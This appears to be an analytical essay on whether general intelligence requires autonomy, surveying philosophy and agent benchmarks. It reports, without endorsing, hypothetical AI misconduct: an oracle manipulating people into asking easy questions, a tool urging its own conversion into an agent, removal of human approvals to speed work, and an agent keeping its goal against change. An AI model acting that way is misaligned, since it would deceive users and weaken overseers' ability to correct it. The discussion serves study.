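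Whether long unaided work is evidence of broad ability therefore depends on what made it long. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because each depends on what the agent learned from the last. Among automatically generated tasks that the test model could solve, 94% needed at most three such turns, however many operations they involved.

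Depth is closely related to gaps in context because, in Huang and colleagues' definition, it comes from details that the instruction leaves open, such as which version of a program is installed. They built 105 deeper tasks, in which the usual method fails and the agent finds this out only by trying it. None of six recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of them. Success on such tasks would be better evidence that an agent can fill gaps than a million puzzle moves, but it wouldn't show breadth, because the tasks all take place in a computer terminal.

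### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI in general as autonomous but not intelligent. His *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) includes language models in this description, and *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* (2023), a critical response, quotes the line "We have liberated agency from intelligence". In earlier work with J. W. Sanders, Floridi set three conditions for being an agent: interacting with the surroundings, changing state without an immediate outside cause, and adapting the rules that govern those changes. A heating controller that learns when the household gets up would arguably meet all three.

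Floridi has also described how designers make intelligence unnecessary by changing a machine's surroundings. A dishwasher doesn't have to handle a sponge at a sink, because its designers built a closed box in which spraying hot water is enough. Waymo's maps similarly reduce how much intelligence its cars need.

Critics question whether such systems are agents. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet the same three conditions, although they are not agents in their own right. The 2023 response argues that it is misleading to describe ChatGPT as improving by itself because it is not a free-standing system.

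Floridi's view conflicts with the necessity claim less than its wording suggests. If "intelligence" means understanding, a machine could lack it and still do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks, which is all that general intelligence requires here. Floridi would then be right that the machine lacks understanding, but the machine could still need general intelligence to handle partly specified tasks.

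### Who had already filled the gaps

Someone who accepts the necessity claim might object that none of these systems had to fill its own gaps. The thermostat's manufacturer decided how it should respond to cold, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy for the puzzle. Evolution shaped the wasp's routine. Human translators chose between *tu* and *vous* millions of times, and the software learned from their choices.

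In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), Barack and Jaegle give this objection some philosophical support. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not separately. Likewise, the driverless car's ability to get a passenger home belongs partly to its maps and the remote staff.

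But Barack and Jaegle apply the argument to people too and conclude that all intelligence is tied to particular tasks and contexts. As with Roitblat's argument about human help, dependence on others can't be enough to discount a success, because then nobody would have general intelligence.

A better version of the objection is that the preparation covered only one kind of work. Waymo's maps don't help with bookkeeping, and its engineers would have to start almost from scratch to build a system to do the shop's accounts. This version defends the necessity claim against the narrow counterexamples. A system that works in many domains without separate preparation for each must itself do the kind of preparation that engineers did for the car, and that may well take general intelligence.

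If preparation can take the place of general intelligence in driving, then autonomy in one domain is not a reason to infer general intelligence. Another million miles without help would show only that the car drives well. Similarly, a coding agent that works alone for a week may be generally intelligent, but the evidence would have to come from other kinds of work.

The objection is harder to apply to language models, because their training text covers law, cookery, plumbing and much else. Training may therefore have filled gaps in hundreds of domains. If defenders of the necessity claim discount success in all of them, almost nothing a language model does could count against the claim. If they count that success, a model that works from loose instructions in those domains but can't learn a new one would refute the claim. Restricting the claim to domains that no preparation covered would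 again make it close to true by definition.

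## General intelligence without autonomy

A language model may have learned a lot about law, cooking and plumbing, but it does nothing with that knowledge until somebody sends it a message. The converse claim implies that such a model, if it had general intelligence, could work alone or easily learn to. Some researchers go further and treat autonomy as part of general intelligence. The usual test case for both ideas is an oracle, a system that answers questions but doesn't start tasks on its own.

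### Oracles and services

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a way to make very capable AI safer. People could isolate the machine and decide for themselves what to do with its answers. Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 is right.

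Bostrom also saw dangers, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern summarises in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle built to maximise its number of correct answers would have a reason to manipulate people into asking easy questions, and to simplify the world so that questions about it became easier to answer. Giving a system the job of answering questions is therefore not enough to make it passive.

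Suppose the shop's owner asks a well-behaved oracle how to make the checkout page faster. A good answer has to fill most of the gaps in the request, for example by aiming for two seconds on an old phone and keeping the fraud check. The owner then does the work, so the oracle has supplied much of the knowledge the job needs without showing any task autonomy.

An oracle that only answers questions may still have the ability to handle partly specified tasks. A short program could query it for the next step, carry out the answer, report the result and repeat. An oracle that answered every question correctly would get each step right, so with this program it could finish the task. A perfect oracle is therefore not a counterexample to the converse claim, that general intelligence brings this ability. A better candidate would be an imperfect oracle that loses track of long tasks and can't easily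 learn to do better.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes general ability as spread over a large collection of AI services, rather than held by one machine that can do everything. Each service has a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a design. When no service exists for a task, other services help to develop one. The collection could then handle almost anything, including tasks that nobody foresaw, without any one service running the whole. Gwern's essay summarises Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

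In the shop, the owner might order one service to find out why the page is slow, another to shrink the pictures and a third to test the result. The owner or a coordinating service would have to fill the gaps between these orders. A coordinator that could start from "run the shop" would itself be performing a partly specified task. Drexler didn't rule out such systems. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a passage in which he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated". His proposal describes how people could have general capability on demand without an autonomous machine, but gives no reason to think that autonomy would be hard to add.

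Computers are a precedent for generality without initiative. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares language models with the ENIAC, a 1945 computer that users could program for many purposes, unlike earlier machines. It did only the jobs people set up for it. But the ENIAC needed a new program for each task, whereas a system with general intelligence has to do or learn the task itself.

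### The Nature comment and its critics

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the title question of their February Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They looked for ability across many domains and strong performance within them, according to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for their university. They considered three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal olympiad results and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They concluded that the best language models meet the first two tiers and that few people meet the third.

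Chen and colleagues grant that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy", a line quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence.

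This reply is mostly about initiative. A coding agent that waits for a request may still be able to complete it without help, just as a plumber who waits for a call can mend a boiler alone. The Delphi comparison makes it plausible that a system could have general intelligence without goal autonomy. It doesn't show whether a system with general intelligence could fail at long jobs once someone had set the goal.

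Will Conner, a self-described non-expert commenting on Daily Nous, thought the reply far too brief. He suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Transferring knowledge between domains is close to what general intelligence means here. Forming new goals could mean setting subgoals, which coding agents routinely do, or choosing final goals. If Conner meant final goals, it is unclear why a system would need to choose its own to do a wide range of tasks for other people.

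Conner also pointed out that autonomy might be necessary for general intelligence without being part of it. Ordinary fires need oxygen, although "fire" doesn't mean "something with oxygen". If general intelligence needs autonomy in this way, imagining an oracle can't show otherwise, just as imagining a fire in a vacuum can't show that one could burn there. The answer would then depend on how real systems acquire and use their abilities.

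Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a tension in the definition. Chen and colleagues start from the idea that a system with general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, but they don't require it to control a body. A similar problem arises for autonomy, because a system that could answer any question about shops but couldn't run one for a year would be unable to do a cognitive task that many people can do. On this reading, some task autonomy is part of AGI, but only because long jobs are among the cognitive tasks that count towards general intelligence.

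Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that the comment weakens the original standards for AGI, which they say include autonomous goal-directed behaviour. They argue that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes. Their history is selective, since Gubrud's 1997 definition didn't mention self-direction, although Goertzel and Pennachin's did. Legg and Hutter's measure, which they also cite, scores agents that act to earn rewards. But a system that only answered questions could be such an agent, so this measure doesn't require a system to work unprompted either.

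In a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources, the two often reached the same rating using different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers. A question-answering system with this tendency could be right about most sources and still be a poor choice to run a shop, because a worker without supervision has to recognise when it doesn't know enough to go ahead.

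Other critics reject the inference from performance to intelligence. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a big enough look-up table could pass any test conducted by keyboard without being intelligent at all. The table would be enormous, since 30 possible characters allow about $5\times10^{147}$ different questions of 100 characters, though Maudlin considers its size irrelevant. But whoever built the table would have had to provide an answer for every question, so no question would be unforeseen, and the table wouldn't have general intelligence as defined here. The example still shows why a tester needs to know how a system got its answers.

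Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, makes the related objection that statistical text prediction is enough to explain what language models do, without inferring intelligence. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the comment, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. But even a complete account wouldn't remove an ability, just as explaining how an aeroplane flies doesn't stop it from flying. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's argument to functionalism, a theory that identifies mental states by what they do. As with Floridi's view, denying that a model thinks wouldn't change the range of tasks it can do.

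### An agenda and a grasp of meaning

*General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents* gives a positive argument for including autonomy. It lists three properties that a generally intelligent system will probably need:

- An autonomous agent acts in pursuit of its own agenda. It prefers some states of its environment to others and chooses actions accordingly.
- A cognitive agent can think about things other than what is in front of it, as when it plans ahead or recalls the past.
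- An intentional agent connects its internal representations to things in the world. "Intentional" here is a philosopher's term for being about something, and has nothing to do with acting on purpose.

The argument for autonomy starts from the view that a mind is a control structure for an autonomous agent. The paper suggests that reduced autonomy in people may cause loss of pleasure or interest, difficulty with attention, or involuntary movements such as those in Tourette's syndrome. It concludes that a complete absence of autonomy must be incompatible with general intelligence.

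These disorders are weak evidence for that. Someone with Tourette's syndrome can be a surgeon or a novelist, so the involuntary movements evidently don't impair general intelligence. Losing interest in everything may stop a person from starting work, but it needn't remove the ability to do it. If anything, the examples suggest that autonomy in this sense and general intelligence can vary separately.

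The paper's standard for autonomy is also lower than its title suggests. A program that learns by trial and reward counts as autonomous, even though its designers chose the reward. Its agenda can be implicit, so the program doesn't need to represent what it prefers. By this standard, a language model trained partly with rewards arguably has an agenda. The paper's claim that general intelligence requires autonomy could then be compatible with Chen and colleagues' claim that it doesn't require independent goals.

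To discuss meaning, the paper uses the example of learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more unknown words. It concludes that BERT, a 2018 language model, couldn't know what its sentences meant without inputs such as images or sounds to go with the words. Many newer models take images and sounds, but whether this gives them beliefs about the world is still disputed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) notes that a model's inconsistent answers to different users are evidence against its having beliefs, but also cites an argument that beliefs might help a model predict text.

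A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) connects intelligence to acting for a purpose. An experienced painter and a child could make the same movements, but only the painter shows skill, because the painter makes each stroke in order to achieve something. On this view, the question is whether a model can represent itself as doing one thing for the sake of another, and the commenter sees no barrier to this in principle. An agent could reason this way in pursuing a user's goal just as well as in pursuing its own.

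### Whether a system has to act in order to learn

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues in *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence* (2023) that passive observation isn't enough to understand causes. If one event regularly follows another, you test whether the first causes the second by preventing the first and seeing whether the second still happens. Artificial general intelligence may therefore have to be "earned through the exercise of agency", by a robot or by software that acts in a simulated world.

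Conclusions drawn from observation alone, such as from a shop's records, can be wrong. Suppose 100 regular customers and 100 newcomers visit a shop, and reviews have no effect on whether anyone buys. Regulars buy 60% of the time and newcomers 10%, and 80 of the regulars read the reviews while only 20 of the newcomers do.

| | Readers | Non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 80, of whom 48 buy | 20, of whom 12 buy |
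| Newcomers | 20, of whom 2 buy | 80, of whom 8 buy |
| **Share who buy** | **50%** | **20%** |

If the owner hid the reviews from a random half of the visitors, about 35% of each group would buy. That result would make the mistake obvious to anyone who had looked only at the bottom row and concluded that reviews more than double sales.

Mitchell is right that intervening is a powerful way to learn about causes, but there are other ways. Scientists know that the Moon causes most of the tides without ever having intervened on it. In the shop example, separating regulars from newcomers in the records would also have shown that reviews made no difference. A language model can also read about experiments that other people carried out. Even a system that learned by intervening during training could keep that knowledge after its developers restricted it to answering questions. Mitchell's argument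 is about how general intelligence arises, so it would not rule out such an oracle.

Gwern's essay adds that a system learns faster when it can choose its own data. Suppose a courier refuses parcels above a secret weight limit between 1 and 1,024 grams. A worker who chooses the weight of each test parcel can halve the range every time and find the limit in 10 tests, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$. With parcels of random weight, the worker would typically need a thousand or more tests to locate the limit as precisely. In idealised problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

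Gwern cites AlphaGo as a real-world example. It first learned to predict moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions the records didn't contain. Similarly, a robot that learned only from random arm movements might never encounter a successful grip.

Gwern counts many other choices as agency, including which parts of an input to examine closely and how long to compute before answering. Most language models already make choices like these, yet they can sit idle until a user types something. This kind of agency, which also includes choosing the next training example, improves learning and prediction, but it doesn't amount to the task autonomy needed to run a shop.

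### Why tools tend to become agents

*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recounts that in 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, predicted that AGI would by default be a tool. He had in mind something like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would work out the best action in the same way and then carry it out. If the two differ only in this last step, turning a very capable tool into an agent should be easy, which supports the converse claim.

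The tool might even recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is itself one of the most effective resources, so the best plan may well involve using it.

Gwern thinks competition would push people in the same direction. If the owner's approvals take up five minutes of a ten-minute job, even an infinitely fast agent could only double the speed of the work. In general, by Amdahl's law, speeding up a share $f$ of a job without limit makes the whole job at most $1/(1-f)$ times faster. The more capable the agent becomes, the more the approvals hold it back, and the more there is to gain from removing them. This would tend to make the most capable systems the most autonomous, which would support the proxy claim even if neither property required the other.

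Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as intelligent as tools. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so the best agent can do anything the best tool can. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Even then, the proof compares only the best possible systems of each kind, so a tool could be less capable than the best agent and still have general intelligence.

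### What language models lacked in 2022

In 2022, a post on an AI research forum proposed "autonomy" as a name for a set of abilities that any AGI should have but that models at the time lacked. These included working for months or years, remembering particular experiences, updating beliefs when the world changed, and keeping the same goals across settings. Models such as GPT-3 learned from a fixed dataset and then stopped. They had a short-term memory for the current text, but nothing in it passed into long-term memory unless people trained the model again.

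The post left open whether autonomy would need very different methods or only a few simple tricks that nobody had seriously tried. It warned against assuming that autonomy would appear by itself as models grew. Some commenters were more confident. One noted that a chatbot's inability to give the date was easy to fix, and predicted that once an AI was truly intelligent, adding autonomy would be trivial. Another thought memory and goals were separate problems, and that solving the memory problem might let a model write a coherent novel without making it any more of an agent.

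Later agents support different sides on different items.

| Missing in 2022 | What later agents do | Was it an easy addition? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the date and the news | The harness supplies the date, and a search tool finds the news | Yes |
| Remembering earlier work | Agents save notes and read them later, but may save the wrong things | Partly |
| Learning during use | A model can use new information in its current context, but its long-term knowledge usually stays fixed until developers retrain it | No |
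| Keeping a goal | The harness keeps the user's instruction in view, usually for one job | Partly |
| Working for a long time | Some agents work alone for 45 minutes or more, but none has clearly shown that it can manage a varied job for years | Partly |

People connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line within weeks of its release to outside developers in June 2020, in an early attempt to make it autonomous. To build the more capable agents that followed, developers also had to train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. Because these models had been trained to work alone, their improvement doesn't show that broad ability produces autonomy. A fairer test would start with a broadly capable model that had never had this training and measure how much it needed to work autonomously.

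It is also uncertain how far autonomy in one domain extends to others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed three studies of agency and found weak positive evidence in narrow domains, but no evidence that autonomy would extend to very different domains without retraining or explicit instruction. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds little evidence so far on whether memory, tools and action change a model's cognitive status.

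The missing memory may matter more for autonomy than for general intelligence. On Daily Nous, David Duffy compared language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs memory. Someone with the syndrome may discuss a problem sensibly and later forget the conversation. Duffy doesn't think such deficits mean a person lacks general intelligence. Yet the same person might be unable to run a shop alone, even with better notes. If Duffy is right, such a person is a more realistic challenge to the converse claim than a perfect oracle. A defender of the claim could reply that severe memory loss also reduces general intelligence, because it reduces the ability to learn new tasks.

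### Could a general intelligence change its own goals?

An agent with an excellent memory may work alone for years and still pursue only the goal it was given. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds it odd to call this autonomy. In philosophy, the word usually means goal autonomy, the capacity to "give oneself the law", as Immanuel Kant put it. Totschnig argues that a general AI could gain this capacity by changing its final goal as its understanding of the world developed.

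The usual view is that a rational agent would refuse. Suppose an agent's final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If it keeps the goal, it expects to make a million. If it adopts the goal of helping people instead, it expects to make a thousand. The agent has to judge both futures by its present goal, and by that standard the change is a disaster. In general, an agent with goal $U$ that is considering a new goal $U'$ will keep the old one whenever

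$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{adopt } U']$$

This will normally be true, because an agent that still wants $U$ will try harder to bring it about.

Totschnig replies that the argument depends on questionable assumptions about goals and values. One problem, according to Dennis's (2020) response to Totschnig, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, is that even "paper clip" needs interpretation. An agent with a broad understanding of the world would know what paper clips are for, and might revise its idea of what to make. Totschnig also thinks that goals get their force from higher values, so an agent could drop a goal that no longer served those values.

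Dennis, a computer scientist, accepts part of this but for different reasons. The inequality gives an agent reason to keep its goal only if it can predict the results of its actions, and no agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent might change its goal by accident. It might also change its goal deliberately if it decides by a quicker or more cautious method than maximising expected value. But Dennis doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. An agent with the fixed aim of serving humanity could start making paper clips, stop when there were enough and move on to something else, and many people would call it fully autonomous.

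A deeper objection comes from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent, so a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Armstrong defends a narrower form of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. If the thesis is right, understanding the world better wouldn't by itself give an agent a reason to want something else, so general intelligence wouldn't guarantee goal autonomy. This doesn't directly contradict Totschnig, who argues only that a general AI may change its goal, because the thesis allows that some agents might.

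The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that Totschnig may be projecting an image of human beings onto AI. People sometimes reconsider what they live for as they learn more, but they also do so because they are bored, bereaved or in love. A machine could understand boredom, bereavement and love without experiencing them.

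## Tests that withhold part of the task

Since 2025, several research groups have given language models the same tasks with and without full instructions, and the models nearly always do worse without them. People would too, so it is more useful to ask why the models do worse.

Suppose an agent speeds up a shop's checkout page by removing the fraud check. If neither the owner nor the shop's files mentioned fraud, the agent lacked context. If the agent read files that described the fraud problem but didn't infer that the check should stay, it lacked an ability. Or it may have guessed when it could have checked the files or asked the owner.

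### One instruction in several pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) withheld information only temporarily. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and split each one into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies at most one more fact per message. The model has all the information it needs if the conversation runs to its end.

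The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, a model's score was 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. When the same pieces arrived together as a list, the models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording did not cause the drop. The models also kept most of their ability. Their scores in good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

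Answering too early caused much of the drop in performance. A model given the rate of 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60, but not yet given the melting rate, may answer three hours, when the right answer is five. Laban and colleagues found that models often made assumptions like this and then relied on their earlier answers even after new facts contradicted them.

They also tried repeating all the facts in one message at the end of the divided conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the original instructions, 91% with the list, 59% with the pieces, and 77% with the pieces followed by the reminder. The reminder contained the same facts as the list, so the 14-point difference between those two scores must come from the conversation before the reminder. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a model's past errors led to new ones.

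These models are now old, but the problem also appears in newer models and on other tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar drop on questions whose answers combine several facts. Letting the model look up documents improved its answers but didn't remove the drop. Lookup methods that did about equally well on complete questions lost different amounts on divided ones, so a good score on complete questions was a poor guide to performance on divided ones.

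### Facts that only the user has

Laban and colleagues' simulated user volunteered the missing facts. In Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, the model has to work out which fact to ask for. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must say how many she has left. If she started with $x_0$ eggs and ate $x_1$, the answer is

$$y = x_0 - x_1, \qquad x_1 = 1$$

Li and colleagues call a problem underspecified when the known values and the rules don't determine the answer. Each of their problems lacks exactly one necessary fact, and the model picks a question to ask from a list. In one problem, the model can find the answer if it asks for $x_0$ but not if it asks for $x_1$.

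The best models of early 2025 chose the right question more than 80% of the time on school mathematics, but less than half the time on logic puzzles and on plans for stacking blocks. Part of the difference may come from the number of options, which averaged 38 for logic and 46 for planning, compared with three or four for mathematics. But models also failed to find the right question for problems they could solve when nothing was withheld. On the planning problems, they tended not to choose "not sure" even when it was an option.

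In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test with coding agents. They took 500 reports of problems in open-source Python programs and had GPT-4o write a vague summary of each. An agent received the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and access to a simulated user who had the full report and would answer questions.

When the researchers required the models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Without an explicit prompt to ask, the models almost never did. Claude Sonnet 4 usually read the code first and then asked about four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, but it searched the code for the files it needed to change even though the user had already named them.

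The reports were public, so a model may have solved some of the vague versions from memory. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) altered 300 programming and database tasks so that each contained three to five gaps, which they called blockers. One request asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without defining "quick". Another contains two requirements that can't both hold. The agent can't find the answers in the files, and there are too many possible answers for a lucky guess, but it can ask a simulated colleague.

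The table shows how often the models succeeded in at least one of three attempts. With full information, they received all the missing answers at the start.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
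| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These falls partly reflect the scoring, because an agent has to resolve every blocker in a task to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks. If a task has four blockers and the model resolves each independently with that probability, its chance of resolving all of them at least once in three attempts is

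$$1 - (1 - 0.61^4)^3 \approx 0.36$$

This is close to the 39% that Trinh and colleagues measured. Moderate success on each gap produces poor results on the whole task, as in the example of ten gaps in one request.

An agent could resolve more blockers by asking about everything, but it would soon wear out its colleagues. Trinh and colleagues therefore combined recall $R$, the share of blockers that the agent resolves, with precision $P$, the share of its questions that concern a real blocker:

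$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on the database tasks, the best result in either domain.

Most gaps also became apparent only after the work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in a database task when it had access to the database, but 11% when it had only the task's description. So asking questions at the start isn't enough, and an agent has to keep noticing what it doesn't know while doing other work.

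### Facts that the agent could find

Workers can fill many gaps in a task's instructions by finding the missing information themselves. Employers expect a new employee, for example, to look up what is in the staff handbook rather than ask about it. In these cases, in Laban and colleagues' terms, nobody needs to supply another piece of the instruction.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested this across a much wider range of work than the coding studies. OpenAI built the test from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, and its tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For one experiment, the researchers cut the normally detailed instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the job and what format to use. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the shorter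 instructions and struggled in particular to work out the context.

The experiment is valuable because it covers many domains, as the necessity claim does, but it tested only one model, GPT-5, released in August 2025. It also doesn't show how much the same cuts would have lowered a person's performance. The professionals had based the tasks on their own work, so they already knew the context that GPT-5 had to reconstruct.

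Missing context seems to cause different mistakes than a missing goal does. *LHAW* (2026) examined failures on 33 long tasks and sorted the missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. When agents didn't know what output the user expected, they tended to produce work that was correct on one reading of the task but didn't fully meet the user's needs. When they lacked context, they made systematically wrong assumptions.

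*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent of these comparisons. In its main example, payments keep timing out at a shop's checkout, and the owner asks for a program that retries them. But the records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will charge customers twice.

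One test consists of 64 tasks in software engineering and research, each with five requirements that a program can check. The instructions cover at most two of the five, and in 39% of the tasks they cover none. The user doesn't know the others, so asking may not help, but the agent can work out each of them from the code, the records or an experiment. Such gaps are common in practice. In 100 real conversations between people and coding agents, 56% of first instructions left out something necessary, and the project would have revealed 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

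Success in the next table means meeting all five requirements. After a failed submission, a simulated user described something that had gone wrong, such as a double charge, and the agent could try again, up to four submissions in all.

| Model | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, fourth submission | Full instruction, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
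| Kimi-K3 | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

The results look less severe when each requirement is counted separately. GPT-5.6-Sol met 89% of the requirements with the full instruction and 49% with the partial one, so it satisfied many that the partial instruction didn't mention.

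The loss was greater in the research tasks than in the software tasks. When an agent broke an unstated requirement in software, running the program usually produced a visible fault. In research, the program could still run after the agent had used the wrong range of data or left out a control. Agents therefore filled gaps more easily when the environment exposed their mistakes, as the earlier discussion of trial and error would suggest.

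Liu and colleagues compare models only with one another, so their results don't show how many of the hidden requirements a good engineer would find. They also used an AI model to draft each task, although people reviewed and repaired the drafts. The size of the drop may depend on how well the requirements were hidden, so it is weaker evidence than the fact that every leading model they tested showed a drop.

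### Games without rules

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can choose from a few actions, but has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are meant to test some of the abilities this requires, including exploring, building a model of the surroundings and setting goals.

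"Setting goals" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the designer has already fixed the goal of each game and the player has to infer it. The games are a good test of filling gaps, but they don't require goal autonomy, since a player who understood the game and chose a different goal would score nothing.

People can solve all the games. The scoring compares an agent with people playing for the first time, and *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar environments, gives the formula. Suppose people in the human baseline take $h_i$ actions on level $i$ and the agent takes $a_i$. The agent's credit for completing that level is

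$$c_i = \min\left(1.15,\,(h_i/a_i)^2\right)$$

If the agent gets as far as the end of level $k$ in a game that has $L$ levels, its score is

$$\frac{\min\left(1+2+\cdots+k,\;\; c_1+2c_2+\cdots+k\,c_k\right)}{1+2+\cdots+L}$$

Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The sum $1+2+\cdots+k$ is an upper limit, so an agent cannot make up for unfinished levels by being quick on the others.

Suppose a game has five levels, the human baseline is 20 actions for each, and an agent completes the first three in 40, 20 and 10 actions. It gets a quarter of the credit for the first level, full credit for the second and 1.15 times the credit for the third. The total is

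$$\frac{1(0.25) + 2(1) + 3(1.15)}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{5.7}{15} = 38\%$$

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes extra actions. An agent that finished every level but took 14 times as many actions as people did would score about 0.5%. A very low score can therefore mean that an agent solved almost nothing, or that it solved a good deal but took far more actions than people did.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% at the launch, the highest of the leading models. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. These scores come from games that the foundation keeps back for its own evaluations, so the models couldn't have just memorised the solutions. But developers had known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar games. The scores show that models became much better at this kind of game, but not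 how far the improvement carries over to other unfamiliar tasks.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day in a different harness (the software that gives a model tools and memory), so the difference between the two scores does not show improvement over time. The 62.7% came from the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing context, which is what the model keeps in view during a long game.

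They do show that something other than missing ability caused much of the model's poor performance in the standard harness. The model could apparently work out the rules of nearly every game when it had good enough support for keeping track of what it had found. Whether to credit the model for this depends on what is being judged. People also play better with a notebook, and a company that wants a job done can use the model and its harness together.

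Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, offer a further explanation for the low early scores. They suspected that ARC-AGI-3 tested two abilities at once, discovering the rules and interpreting the pictures, so they translated five of its games into short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored only 0.37% on the full test at its launch, beat all five in about as many steps as people took. Five games are a small sample, but the result suggests that at least part of the difficulty was visual.

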